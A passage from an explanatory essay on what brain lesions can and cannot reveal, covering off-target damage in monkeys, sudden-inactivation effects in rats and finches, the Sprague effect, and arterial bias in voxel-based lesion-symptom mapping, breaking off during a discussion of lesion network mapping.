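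NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* offers a possible reason. Computers tend either to crash or to run, whereas brain damage more often changes behaviour by degrees, which could tell researchers more. The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of nerve cells in larval zebrafish. Some lesions made the fish swim less vigorously, as expected. Another, in an area that researchers thought important for swimming, made them swim more often. Graded results like these give more detail than a list of crashes, although the increase in swimming resembles Gregory's howling radio. The contrast between computers and brains is also partly due to Jonas and Kording's all-or-nothing scoring.

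Graded scores don't remove the difficulty. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag describe a small network that played Space Invaders, averaging 337 points against 148 for random play. The network couldn't adapt to damage because its connections were fixed. Silencing one neuron along with all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score. Yet cutting just one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more harm than cutting any other connection in the network. Someone who had tested only whole neurons would have dismissed this one as unimportant.

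### Would better tasks or larger lesions have helped?

A participant in the question-and-answer session objected that a chip has a very limited range of behaviours. In a monkey, the participant argued, a lesion can impair reaching but spare grasping, and this surely tells researchers something about the damaged pathway. Jonas answered that a microprocessor can in principle run any program, but he conceded that this small one, with so few behaviours, was more like a worm than a mouse.

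The complaint is partly justified, because the "Donkey Kong transistors" resulted from choosing games as the behaviours. Reaching and grasping are probably better choices for a monkey than video games are for a chip. But readers can see that Donkey Kong is a poor choice only because they already know that the chip adds, compares and stores numbers. No one has a comparable list for the monkey's brain, and the lesion data would look the same whether reaching is one of its basic operations or, like a game, a combination of operations that also serve many other purposes.

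Another proposal is to damage larger units. The Atari console had a separate graphics chip, the Television Interface Adaptor, and destroying it would presumably ruin the picture but leave the processor's arithmetic intact. In the journal version of their paper, Jonas and Kording accept that such a lesion might coarsely separate functions, but deny that this would amount to understanding.

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already described a similar case. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have suffered hammer blows, picks out the few whose only problem is the display, and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. She concludes, correctly, that the card is necessary for a proper display. She then maps the hard disks and the USB ports, and Brown asks whether she has understood how the computer works. *Predictive coding and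 stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) describes the chip study as a real version of Brown's thought experiment.

Larger lesions can produce useful results, as their defenders say. Unlike "this is a Donkey Kong transistor", the claim "the video card is needed for the display" is true and would help a repairer. But it is a modest result, because it doesn't show how the card turns numbers into a picture. Larger lesions also help only when different behaviours use different units. Every game needs the part of the processor that decodes instructions, so destroying the whole decoder would stop all three games and reveal no difference between them. Brown's neuropsychologist succeeds because the manufacturer put the display circuits on a separate card.

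Jonas and Kording concede most to the suggestion that they should have isolated a single operation. They wrote that the lesions could have given more meaningful results if they had made the processor perform the same mathematical operation at every step. They used games because it is extremely difficult, and may be impossible, for neuroscientists to find a behaviour that requires only one aspect of the brain.

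Even on a chip, isolating an operation would take some care. A program that only added 1 and 1 would make the first carry wire look essential and the second look useless, so the experimenter would have to vary the numbers. The experimenter would also need a second program for comparison, because any program that adds must fetch and decode its instructions, and a lesion that prevents fetching will prevent addition too. If the second program fetched and decoded in much the same way but only copied numbers, then transistors that mattered to the first program and not to the second would be good candidates for parts of the adder. But an experimenter would be unlikely to design this comparison without already suspecting that addition was one of the chip's basic operations. Jonas and Kording similarly remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor contained them.

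NeuWrite West suggests leaving the games aside and working on one small circuit at a time, setting its inputs and reading its outputs. Doing this with the three-bit adder would quickly show that it adds. The same essay points out that this is harder with a brain, because the experimenter must first know where one module stops and another begins. Engineers have named the modules of the 6502 and know which area of silicon each one covers. Jonas and Kording note that researchers draw the brain's module boundaries mainly from anatomy, and that even specialists disagree about them.

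## When does damage in one place cause a deficit that belongs to another?

Jonas and Kording could disable any transistor on their chip without touching the ones around it, but nobody can do that in a brain. A surgeon has to cut through some tissue to reach the rest, and the region he removes usually contains nerve fibres that pass through it to other regions. Even if he destroyed only the cells he meant to, other regions would suddenly lose those cells' signals. So a deficit may come from unintended damage, or from a malfunction in tissue he never touched. For these reasons, later experiments have overturned some conclusions drawn from lesions, even in animal research.

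### Cutting into the neighbours

H.M.'s surgeons removed his hippocampus, his amygdala (a small structure just in front of it) and much of the surrounding temporal lobe, so his amnesia could not show which of these he had needed for memory. Mishkin (1978), in *Memory in monkeys severely impaired by combined but not by separate removal*, tested the effects of removing the hippocampus and amygdala separately and together. His monkeys had learned a recognition task, in which they saw an object and later had to choose a new object over it. Monkeys that lost only the amygdala or only the hippocampus did slightly worse than before, while those that lost both did very badly. The natural conclusion was that both structures support recognition memory, and that either one alone can largely sustain it.

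Mishkin removed the tissue by aspiration, sucking it out through a fine tube. Reaching the amygdala or the hippocampus this way unavoidably damages the rhinal cortex, a strip beside them on the underside of the temporal lobe. The monkeys that lost both structures had probably also lost more of this strip than the others, so that damage might have caused their severe deficit.

Murray and Mishkin (1986), in *Visual recognition in monkeys following rhinal cortical ablations*, removed the rhinal cortex on purpose, together with either the amygdala or the hippocampus. Monkeys that lost the rhinal cortex and the amygdala had a severe deficit, which is hard to explain if the hippocampus, which they still had, can support most visual recognition alone. But the deficit was only mild in monkeys that lost the rhinal cortex and the hippocampus, which is hard to explain if only the rhinal cortex matters.

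*Methods matter* summarises later experiments in which lesions of the rhinal cortex that spared the amygdala and hippocampus caused memory deficits like the ones Mishkin had found. When experimenters instead destroyed the amygdala and hippocampus with a toxin that left the rhinal cortex and nearby fibres in place, the monkeys had no deficit. Little remains of the original argument for the role of the amygdala and hippocampus, at least for this task. These results don't show that the hippocampus has no part in memory, because telling a new object from a familiar one is a narrow test and H.M.'s difficulties were much broader.

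H.M.'s lesion also differed from what researchers had assumed. A post-mortem examination found that the surgeons had left parts of his amygdala and hippocampus behind and had damaged the white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect regions. In 1978, as Squire and Zola-Morgan (1991) recount, Horel had proposed that removing the medial temporal lobe would also damage the temporal stem, a band of white matter close to the hippocampus, and that this damage was what destroyed memory. The toxin experiment doesn't exclude his idea, since it spared the fibres as well as the rhinal cortex. A similar suspicion about another part of the brain proved largely right.

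### Cutting fibres that only pass through

The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. People with damage there often become impulsive and have trouble controlling their emotions. They also do badly at reversal learning. In the version of this task used with monkeys, food is always under one of two objects. Once the monkey reliably picks that object, the experimenter moves the food to the other. Monkeys whose orbitofrontal cortex had been removed by suction (aspiration) were slow to switch. Researchers concluded that the region inhibits responses that are no longer rewarded.

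Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, tested this by damaging the region in a different way. They injected a toxin that overstimulates nerve cells until they die but spares fibres of passage, the fibres that run through a region without starting or ending there. Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, point out how closely the two groups of macaques matched. The animals came from one laboratory, trained in the same way on the same apparatus, and had lesions of similar extent within the same boundaries. The experimenters compared them on three tests:

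| Test | After aspiration | After the toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the other object when the food moves | impaired | normal |
| Reaching for food near a fake snake | abnormal | normal |
| Choosing less of a food after eating one's fill of it | impaired | impaired |

The two columns disagree on both of the tests that supported the inhibitory control account, so the location of the damage is not all that matters. Rudebeck and colleagues then aspirated a small part of the orbitofrontal cortex, chosen to cut the passing fibres. Killing most of the region's cells had not caused such deficits, but according to *Methods matter*, these monkeys had deficits on the first two tests similar to those of monkeys that had lost the whole region.

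In the third test, monkeys with either kind of lesion kept choosing a food they had just eaten too much of, so cells in the orbitofrontal cortex itself probably help to update an option's current value. In line with this, *The orbitofrontal oracle* (Rudebeck and Murray, 2014) describes the region in terms of predicting and evaluating the outcomes of particular choices, whereas older accounts stressed suppressing behaviour.

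It is less clear which fibres matter. Eldridge and colleagues examined one candidate, the fibres that carry the chemical messenger acetylcholine to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of each hemisphere. They aspirated the orbitofrontal cortex on one side in three macaques and later stained the brains for an enzyme that marks these fibres. The front part of the anterior cingulate had clearly less of the enzyme on the operated side. The striatum, a deep structure that gets most of its acetylcholine from local cells, showed no difference between the sides. The operation therefore almost certainly cut fibres on their way to the cingulate. The study does not establish that this is why monkeys fail at reversals. Eldridge and colleagues did not test behaviour, because a lesion on one side rarely has a lasting effect on it. Removing the anterior cingulate also causes a milder reversal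 deficit than orbitofrontal aspiration does, so other fibres are probably involved too.

The comparison does not rule out a role for some parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* reports an experiment in which nine macaques learned reversal tasks. Scans before and after training showed changes in their grey matter, the tissue that contains the nerve cells. The changes were prominent at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, where it meets the insula, and also appeared at its outer edge, in the cingulate and in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Ten macaques that learned similar tasks without reversals, and ten that learned nothing, served as controls. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests a circuit that includes some orbitofrontal tissue.

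The finding may not carry over to other species either. *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* notes that many researchers have found temporary reversal deficits in rodents and New World monkeys after lesions that spare fibres. Studies of human patients can't easily settle the question, because strokes and wounds usually damage cortex and white matter together, which is also one reason why maps drawn from stroke patients can mislead. The same doubt applies to neglect, a condition in which a patient ignores one side of space. Neurologists associate neglect with damage to the parietal lobe, but *Methods matter* cites an experiment in which parietal lesions caused it in monkeys only if they also severed the white matter underneath.

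### A sudden loss of input

A region can also stop working properly, even if it and its fibres are undamaged, because a region that used to send it signals has been destroyed. In 1914 the neurologist Constantin von Monakow used the term diaschisis, from a Greek word meaning "shocked throughout", for a sudden disturbance in one part of the brain after damage to a connected part. Doctors adopted the idea because it could explain symptoms that the site of the damage could not. For example, a stroke in one cerebral hemisphere can lower blood flow and metabolism in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which has lost much of its excitatory input.

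The disturbance can start quickly and reach distant regions. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, researchers silenced the motor cortex of the left hemisphere with a drug and recorded from 293 nerve cells in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres. Half an hour after the injection, some cells that normally fired during hand movements had gone quiet, and others that had been nearly silent were firing in bursts. In *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009) simulated lesions in a model cortex of 998 small regions, using connections taken from scans of five men. They deleted 50 neighbouring regions at a time and counted how many of the nearly 500,000 correlations between regions' activity changed, excluding those that involved deleted regions. One lesion on the midline, towards the front, changed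 more than 26,000 correlations, while one in the visual cortex changed fewer than 2,000.

A change in a distant region's activity doesn't by itself show that the deficit comes from that region. To show that, an experimenter needs to be able to test separately whether the behaviour depends on each region. The best example began with a study of motor cortex in rats.

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, trained rats to press a lever twice with a set interval between the presses, typically 700 milliseconds. They rewarded only the timing, so each rat worked out its own way of filling the interval, and after enough practice it repeated those movements very precisely. The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex of trained rats. Bence Ölveczky, whose laboratory ran the experiment, had shared the general assumption that such learned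 skills come from the motor cortex, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015). But on the first day back, each rat performed the task with its old movements. Rats that lost the motor cortex before training never acquired such movements; Ölveczky's slides (2015) list 11 rats with lesions and 15 without in this learning test. The motor cortex seems to be necessary for learning this skill but not for performing it afterward.

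If so, switching off the motor cortex for an hour should do a trained rat no harm. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, tested this in five trained rats by injecting muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells for a few hours, on the side of the brain that controls the preferred paw. The drug directly affected far less tissue than the earlier lesions had destroyed, yet the rats' performance collapsed. Even the rat that got the weakest dose lost its precise movements. The experimenters later destroyed that rat's motor cortex, and ten days after the operation it performed as well as ever. In another five rats, they stimulated the motor cortex with light during the task, and pulses too weak to move a resting rat also spoiled the sequence.

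One explanation is that structures deeper in the brain produce the skill, and that they can work without the motor cortex but are disrupted when it suddenly goes silent. Nobody had traced those circuits in the rat well enough to check. Otchy and colleagues therefore studied the zebra finch, which learns a courtship song and whose song circuit researchers know in detail. In this circuit, an area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song.

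Five finches that had lost Nif on both sides began to sing again two days after the operation, and their songs were much as before. Otchy and colleagues also injected muscimol into Nif in five birds. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but badly, and their songs resembled the babbling of young finches and the songs of adults that have lost HVC. To check that the drug had not leaked into HVC, the researchers injected the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, and found no effect.

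They then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current. The current destroyed more than 80 per cent of Nif in only four of the eleven birds, so the main results come from those four. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped immediately and recovered over the following hours. The birds started singing again after a little over an hour on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during song was back to normal by the third. HVC's activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif, so the current itself is unlikely to have caused the change.

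The recordings came from only four birds, but they fit the other results well. The finches sang badly because HVC had lost a source of excitation and was working badly. Otchy and colleagues suggest that its cells then compensated by becoming easier to excite. In their computer model of HVC, each group of cells triggers the next. Removing the input from Nif made this chain run slowly and often stop partway, and letting the cells adjust their own excitability largely corrected this.

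Nif may still contribute to song in an intact finch, where HVC receives excitation from Nif and is tuned to it. Nif's role is then something like that of the garage door's power supply, except that HVC can adjust to doing without Nif. The experiment makes it very hard to believe that the song is stored in Nif, although someone who had tried only muscimol might well have concluded that it was.

The result for rats may also be narrower than "motor cortex is not needed for learned movements". In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, researchers used light to silence the cortex of mice trained to reach for a food pellet, and found that the mice needed it both to start and to carry out the reach. They offered two explanations for the disagreement with Kawai and colleagues. The first is that silencing the cortex with light is more sudden than a lesion, and the finches show why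 that could matter. The second is that reaching for a pellet requires the animal to aim at a point in space, whereas the lever task mainly requires timing. One rat in the lever study made precise movements to the lever, and its performance fell significantly after the lesion. A useful test would be to destroy the cortex in mice that already know how to reach, keep them from practising for a week or so, and then see whether they can still do it.

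*Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022) has since supported the original conclusion about the lever task with more selective lesions. Silencing only the motor cortex cells that project to the striatum stopped rats from learning the skill but had no effect on rats that already knew it. Silencing the cells that project there from the thalamus, another deep structure, made trained rats revert to the lever pressing typical of their species. They could not relearn the task.

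### A second lesion that undoes the first

Removing tissue can also restore a behaviour. In the 1960s James Sprague studied cats that had lost visual areas of the cortex on one side and no longer responded to things on the other side of space. When he then damaged the superior colliculus opposite the cortical lesion, a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head towards things, the cats began to respond again. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*, report that other researchers reproduced this Sprague effect with the two lesions in either order, and with lesions at other sites in cats and rats. Human cases are rare, but one patient with damage to the right parietal lobe ignored the left side of space until a second lesion, in the left frontal lobe, reversed the neglect.

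The second stage of Sprague's experiment shows that a cat can notice things on that side without the visual cortex it lost, or can at least learn to. The first stage alone would probably suggest that it needs that cortex. According to one common explanation, the two colliculi inhibit each other, and the cortex on each side supports the colliculus below it. Removing the cortex on one side leaves the colliculus there without support, and the other colliculus suppresses it. Destroying the other colliculus ends the suppression. On this account, the cortical damage caused the deficit by stopping an undamaged colliculus from working.

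Similarly, testing the garage door with remotes and buttons could not show whether the missing part was the motor or the spring that held back the locking bolt. Removing the bolt as well would show which it was, because the door would open again if the spring was missing and stay shut if the motor was.

Sajid and colleagues discuss a second explanation, in which the new lesion makes the surviving tissue more plastic instead of releasing a suppressed circuit, so that the animal can relearn what it lost. They simulated this in a model that repeats words. The intact model got about 95 per cent right, and a first lesion reduced that to 62 per cent. A mild second lesion elsewhere in the model raised it to 84.5 per cent, while a severe one lowered it to 34 per cent. They present the model to illustrate how such an effect could arise, not to explain what happened in the animals.

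If the second lesion released a suppressed circuit, the cats had the ability throughout and the first lesion only masked it. If the second lesion allowed relearning, the cats had lost the ability and later acquired a substitute. The speed of recovery might help decide between the two explanations, since release should work quickly and relearning should take practice. Neither explanation implies that the visual cortex is idle, because the cats recovered their responses to things on the neglected side, which is only a small part of what an animal uses vision for.

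### Recovery and relearning

After a lesion, other regions may take over the work of the missing part, or the animal may find another way to do the task. Normal performance months later is therefore weak evidence about what the part used to do. For this reason, we cannot conclude from the finches that the lasting effect of a lesion is the real one and the immediate effect is an artefact. *Methods matter* counts the possibility of such compensation in favour of temporary lesions, which leave little time for it.

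The reply seems to be right in the case of eye movements. The superior colliculus and the frontal eye field, an area of the frontal lobe, can both trigger saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another. Monkeys that permanently lose one of the two soon make saccades again, while monkeys that lose both have lasting deficits. This suggested two independent pathways. But when experimenters temporarily silenced the colliculus and then stimulated the frontal eye field electrically, they produced a saccade in only about half of the cases, and the eyes landed in abnormally variable places. *Methods matter* takes this to mean that the surviving pathway can compensate, but only after a delay. If so, the permanent lesions had made the two pathways look more independent than they are in an intact monkey. Given the finches, though, the sudden loss of the colliculus might have disturbed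 the brainstem circuits that both pathways use, and the result as described doesn't rule this out.

Otchy and colleagues expected relearning to be offered as an explanation and chose behaviours that would let them test it. An animal that has lost part of its visual or motor system practises seeing and moving whenever it is awake, so an experimenter can't prevent it from relearning, but he can keep a rat away from a lever. Kawai's rats had no access to the task between the operation and the test, yet each still used its own distinctive movements in the first session. A rat that had to learn the task again would need many trials and would have no reason to arrive at the same movements. Relearning is therefore a poor explanation for these rats, and also for the finches that lost Nif on both sides, which did not sing again until they could sing normally.

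This supports the conclusion that the details of the rat's movements were stored somewhere outside the lost tissue, since they survived without it. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the motor cortex contributes nothing when an intact rat performs the skill. The remaining circuits had at least five days to readjust, and an intact rat might rely on the motor cortex for something those circuits can learn to do without, even with no practice.

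Recovered behaviour doesn't guarantee that the surviving circuit works as it did before. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers used an injection to permanently silence the inhibitory cells in HVC. The finches' songs deteriorated and then recovered. Yet 70 days after the injection, the average firing rate in HVC was still lower than in control birds, and the rate in the next area of the song circuit was higher.

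Nor is a quick test always free of compensation. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues, who labelled the hippocampal cells that had been active while an animal was in a place it associated with cocaine. When they silenced those cells with light, other cells in the same region that had been quiet became active, and the animal lost its preference for the place. The change in behaviour may have had as much to do with the newly active cells as with the silenced ones. (Language models can also compensate for an ablation immediately, without any further training.)

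The best time to test after a lesion therefore depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The table applies only if the damage is confined to the intended region, and the monkey experiments show that this can't be taken for granted.

| Timing | What a deficit can show | What normal performance can show |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent lesion before training | The animal can't acquire the skill, or can't perform it, without the region | The rest of the brain can both learn the skill and perform it |
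| Brief inactivation after training | The behaviour currently depends on the region, or on a circuit that its sudden silence disturbs | The behaviour doesn't currently need the region |
| Permanent lesion after training, tested days later without practice | The remaining circuits can't restore the behaviour just by readjusting | What the animal learned survives outside the region |
| Permanent lesion after training, tested after long practice | The animal couldn't replace what it lost in the time it had | Some way of doing the task exists without the region, though it may be new |

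A deficit in the first row is much more informative when performance in the third is normal. Kawai and colleagues could say that their rats needed the motor cortex for learning because they had already shown that trained rats could perform without it. Disagreement between the second and third rows is also informative, but the experimenter needs recordings from the connected regions, like those from HVC, to tell whether the brief inactivation revealed the region's own contribution or a disturbance somewhere else. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling nerve cells with light, was not surprised that temporary and permanent lesions had different effects in the rats and finches. He said that the brain works on several timescales and that any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

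In people, evidence from permanent damage and from temporary stimulation can point in opposite directions. *Methods matter* cites patients with permanent damage to the frontal eye field, who have trouble suppressing unwanted eye movements, and healthy volunteers in whom magnetic stimulation of the same area improved suppression. Researchers can rarely do in people what Otchy and colleagues did in finches, because they can't usually record from the connected regions as the damage occurs, and they can't stop a patient from speaking, looking and moving for the months between a stroke and the test.

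## Why do maps drawn from stroke patients point to the wrong place?

Researchers can't choose where a stroke occurs, but they can compare many stroke patients. If an ability depends on a piece of tissue, patients who have lost the ability should have damage there, and patients who have kept it should not. Researchers usually make this comparison with voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping, which Bates and colleagues introduced in 2003. The method is objective and easy to repeat, but repeating it can produce the same error each time.

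### Comparing patients point by point

The procedure has five steps:

1. Scan each patient's brain and outline the damage, by hand or with software.
2. Stretch every scan to fit one standard brain, so that a given point is roughly the same anatomical place in everyone.
3. Divide the standard brain into small cubes called voxels, often 2 millimetres across.
4. At each voxel, split the patients into those with damage there and those without, and compare the two groups' scores on the test of interest.
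5. Correct for the number of comparisons, and mark the voxels where the difference is still significant.

The last step matters because a map can involve 90,000 comparisons. If damage made no difference anywhere, about 900 voxels would still pass a threshold of 1 in 100 by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 1 in 9 million for each voxel. Researchers usually also adjust for the total size of the lesion, because a large lesion is more likely to include any given piece of tissue, whether or not that tissue matters.

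Before voxel-based mapping, researchers often overlaid patients' lesions and looked for the place where most of them overlapped. As Moore and colleagues point out, such an overlay can't show whether damage there is statistically related to the deficit, and it favours areas that large lesions tend to include. Voxel-based mapping was an improvement in both respects.

It still depends on which lesions the patients happen to have. It can't show anything about tissue that either none or all of the patients have lost. It can also produce absurd results, because everyone in the study has a lesion somewhere. Moore and colleagues imagine a study of language in which damage to the right hemisphere seems to improve performance. The patients with right-sided damage do better only because their strokes missed the left hemisphere, where most people's language areas are.

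### A hundred patients

A more serious problem arises when strokes regularly destroy two areas together. Suppose damage to either of two areas, A1 or A2, makes a patient lose an ability. A third area, B, lies between them and contributes nothing to the ability. Among a hundred stroke patients, thirty have damage to A1 and B, thirty have damage to A2 and B, and forty have damage elsewhere. Only the first sixty patients have lost the ability.

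| Area | Deficit rate when damaged | Deficit rate when spared |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| A2 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| B | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

All three areas would probably pass the significance test, but B would have by far the strongest association with the deficit. The association with A1 is weaker because thirty patients have the deficit with A1 intact, having lost A2 instead. Damage to either of the two areas that matter can cause the deficit, so patients who lost only one of them weaken the apparent association with the other, while both groups strengthen the association with B. A researcher who reports either the strongest point on the map or the centre of the marked region will therefore name B.

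If the study had included a thousand patients in the same proportions, every percentage in the table would be the same and the result for B would be more statistically significant. A second hospital that repeated the study would probably find B too.

The example also counts against Broca's premise that a convolution damaged in every case of lost speech must be the seat of speech. In the example, every lesion that causes the deficit includes B, yet B has nothing to do with the ability. Leborgne had lost the insula as well as part of the frontal lobe. The main artery to the side of the brain runs over the insula and sends branches to the areas around it, so a blockage can easily damage both the insula and the frontal lobe. A long series of patients like Leborgne might therefore have seemed to confirm Broca's theory without showing which of the two areas mattered.

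Arteries make this pattern likely in real patients. A blocked artery deprives the tissue that it and its branches supply of blood. If B lies near the trunk of an artery, and A1 and A2 lie along different branches, B may be damaged along with either of them. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, call the part of a lesion that causes the symptom "critical" and the rest "incidental". They stress that nobody can separate the two in a single patient.

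### Testing the maps on invented deficits

Measuring the resulting errors requires knowing where the critical tissue really is, which is what the maps are supposed to reveal. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, avoided this problem by combining real lesions with invented deficits. They collected scans from 581 people with recent strokes at University College London Hospitals and mirrored all the lesions onto one hemisphere. For each of the 90,469 voxels damaged in at least four patients, they supposed that damage to that voxel always caused a deficit and that nothing else did, and labelled the patients accordingly. They then ran the standard analysis on these labels and measured the distance from the voxel to the centre of the region the analysis marked.

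The average error was 15.7 millimetres, enough to move a function from one lobe to another, or from the cortex to the white matter beneath it. The errors broadly followed the arteries, so they didn't point in all directions and average out, as they would have if the incidental damage had been random. The analysis tended to shift places on the surface of the brain into the deep white matter, and places in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes towards the middle cerebral artery, which runs over the insula.

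Mah and colleagues also tried larger areas, because it isn't realistic for a deficit to depend on one tiny cube of tissue. They used Brodmann areas, a standard numbered division of the cortex, and assumed that losing at least a fifth of an area caused a deficit nine times out of ten. The average error was 15.9 millimetres. Measuring from the strongest point on the map, rather than from its centre, reduced the error only to 15.2 millimetres.

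In the single-voxel simulations, the marked region always included the true voxel, so a researcher who concluded only that the critical tissue was somewhere in that region would have been right. But Mah and colleagues say that researchers usually report the centre of the region, or the structure that contains most of it. They add that when damage to any part of a larger area can cause the deficit, the strongest point may fall outside that area, as it does in the example of the hundred patients.

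They also argue that real deficits, which are messier than invented ones, could only make the errors larger, because errors from different sources add up. This seems too strong, since two errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. But there is no reason to expect errors to cancel in general, and a researcher cannot tell when they do.

### A dispute over neglect

Researchers have long disagreed about which brain damage causes neglect of one side of space. Some evidence from lesions and brain imaging pointed to two areas, Brodmann area 39 in the parietal lobe and area 44 in the frontal lobe. Another lesion study pointed to just one, the superior temporal gyrus, the top fold of the temporal lobe.

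Mah and colleagues used their 581 patients to test whether the same facts could have led to both sides' conclusions. They invented a deficit that followed damage to area 39 or area 44 and ran the standard analysis. The region it marked lay mostly outside both areas and was centred in the superior temporal gyrus. Areas 39 and 44 correspond to A1 and A2, and the superior temporal gyrus corresponds to B.

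Mah and colleagues cautioned that their simulation doesn't prove that neglect comes from areas 39 and 44. It shows that the lesion study could have produced the same result even if the superior temporal gyrus had no part in neglect. The superior temporal gyrus may still be responsible, since damage there would presumably produce a similar map. It's also possible that none of the three areas is responsible. Monkeys with parietal lesions developed neglect only when the lesion also cut the white matter, which suggests that the important damage may be to connections.

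Studies of picture naming give similarly varied locations, from the tip of the temporal lobe to its rear. Mah and colleagues invented a deficit that depended on one area at each end, and the resulting map pointed much more strongly to the area at the tip, although it was smaller. They thought this was probably because damage near the middle cerebral artery varies less from patient to patient.

### Do multivariate maps do better?

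The standard method analyzes each voxel separately. Mah and colleagues proposed analyzing them all together. They trained a program called a support vector machine to predict, from the whole pattern of a patient's damage, whether the patient had the invented deficit. The program gives each voxel a weight based on how much damage there counts towards the prediction, and the heavily weighted voxels form the map. To check that the predictions held for new patients, they repeatedly trained the program on 556 patients and tested it on the other 25.

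In the neglect simulation, the program correctly classified 80 per cent of the patients with the deficit and 97 per cent of those without it. The voxels it weighted heavily were in areas 39 and 44, and the false result in the superior temporal gyrus disappeared. In the picture-naming simulation, the error was much smaller.

The hundred patients show why this can work and why it sometimes can't. The patients who have lost B are exactly those who have lost A1 or A2, so the theory that B matters and the theory that A1 and A2 matter make the same prediction about every patient. No statistical method can be used to tell the two theories apart.

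Ten more patients who have lost only B and are perfectly normal would contradict the theory that B matters. Yet the standard method still selects B, because 86 per cent of patients with damage to B have the deficit, against none of those without. For A1 the figures are 100 per cent and 38 per cent, a smaller difference. A multivariate method can give weight to A1 and A2 and none to B, and so classify all 110 patients correctly, whereas a rule based on B alone gets ten of them wrong. The multivariate method's advantage is that it can use the ten exceptional patients, without whom it could not find the right answer.

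Such patients are rare if the layout of the arteries makes strokes tend to damage the areas together. This is one reason Mah and colleagues thought their method would need hundreds or thousands of cases and said it was not a panacea. They had also tested it only on deficits that depended on two areas.

Later simulations produced more mixed results for multivariate methods. *Methodological choices strongly modulate the sensitivity and specificity of lesion-symptom mapping analyses* used routine scans from 959 stroke survivors to examine how such choices affect the maps. Multivariate maps matched the true region better overall, but standard maps hit the region more often and covered more of it. Both can be true. If the true region has 100 voxels, a map that marks 300 voxels, 90 of them correctly, covers most of the region, but most of what it marks is wrong. A map that marks 80 voxels, 60 of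 them correctly, covers less of the region but matches it better overall. A surgeon who wants to avoid critical tissue might reasonably prefer the first map, while someone who wants to know what a particular area does should usually prefer the second.

Simulations probably make every method look better than it is. Seghier and Price list ten complications that affect real patients, and note that existing simulations have dealt with only one or two of them. For example, people may use different regions for the same ability and may recover at different speeds, so two patients with the same lesion may have different deficits.

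Multivariate methods have not settled the dispute over neglect either. Moore and colleagues describe a study that used one to map patients' errors in marking the middle of a line, a common test for neglect. The study linked these errors to damage in the right inferior parietal lobe, the basal ganglia deep in the brain, and several bundles of white matter. This fits the idea that neglect has more than one source, but it can't show that the same damage causes every form of neglect.

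Another approach is to study patients whose lesions have a different cause. Tumours don't follow the arteries as strokes do, so some tumour patients might have lost B without A1 or A2. But tumours are also more common in some places than in others. Nave, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond one-to-one mappings*, studied 252 people after surgery for slow-growing brain tumours, and the tissue removed was concentrated in the insula and the tip of the temporal lobe. They say that the clustering of damage still poses a fundamental challenge for causal inference. They also note that people with such tumours can lose cortex without any visible effect on their behaviour, which may reflect compensation. Even so, an area identified in both stroke and tumour patients would be more credible than one identified in only one group, because the two sets of lesions are biased in different ways.

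### From places to networks

All these maps show where tissue has died. A scan of the damage alone won't reveal an intact region that has stopped working properly because it lost its input, as happened in the finches. A map of single places also can't easily explain why patients whose lesions don't overlap sometimes have the same symptom.

Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues developed lesion network mapping in 2015 to deal with such cases. They proposed that lesions in different places might cause the same symptom by disrupting the same network. Researchers place each patient's lesion on the standard brain. For each lesion, they use a reference set of scans, often from 1,000 healthy people at rest, to map how closely activity at that site rises and falls with activity everywhere else in the brain. They then average the maps, or look for places connected to most of the lesions, and call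 the result the network for the symptom.

By early 2026, more than 200 studies had used the method and at least seven clinical trials were relying on the networks it produced, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. The networks cover conditions as different as migraine, addiction and stuttering. Martijn van den Heuvel became suspicious when he tried the method on psychosis and noticed that the published psychosis network closely resembled those for addiction and depression.

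van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, traced the resemblance to the arithmetic. The healthy people's scans can be condensed into a single table, *C*, in which the entry *C*(*i*, *r*) says how strongly regions *i* and *r* are correlated. The map for a lesion in region *i* is just row *i* of the table. For *n* patients with one damaged region each, the value of the final map at region *r* is, apart from scaling:

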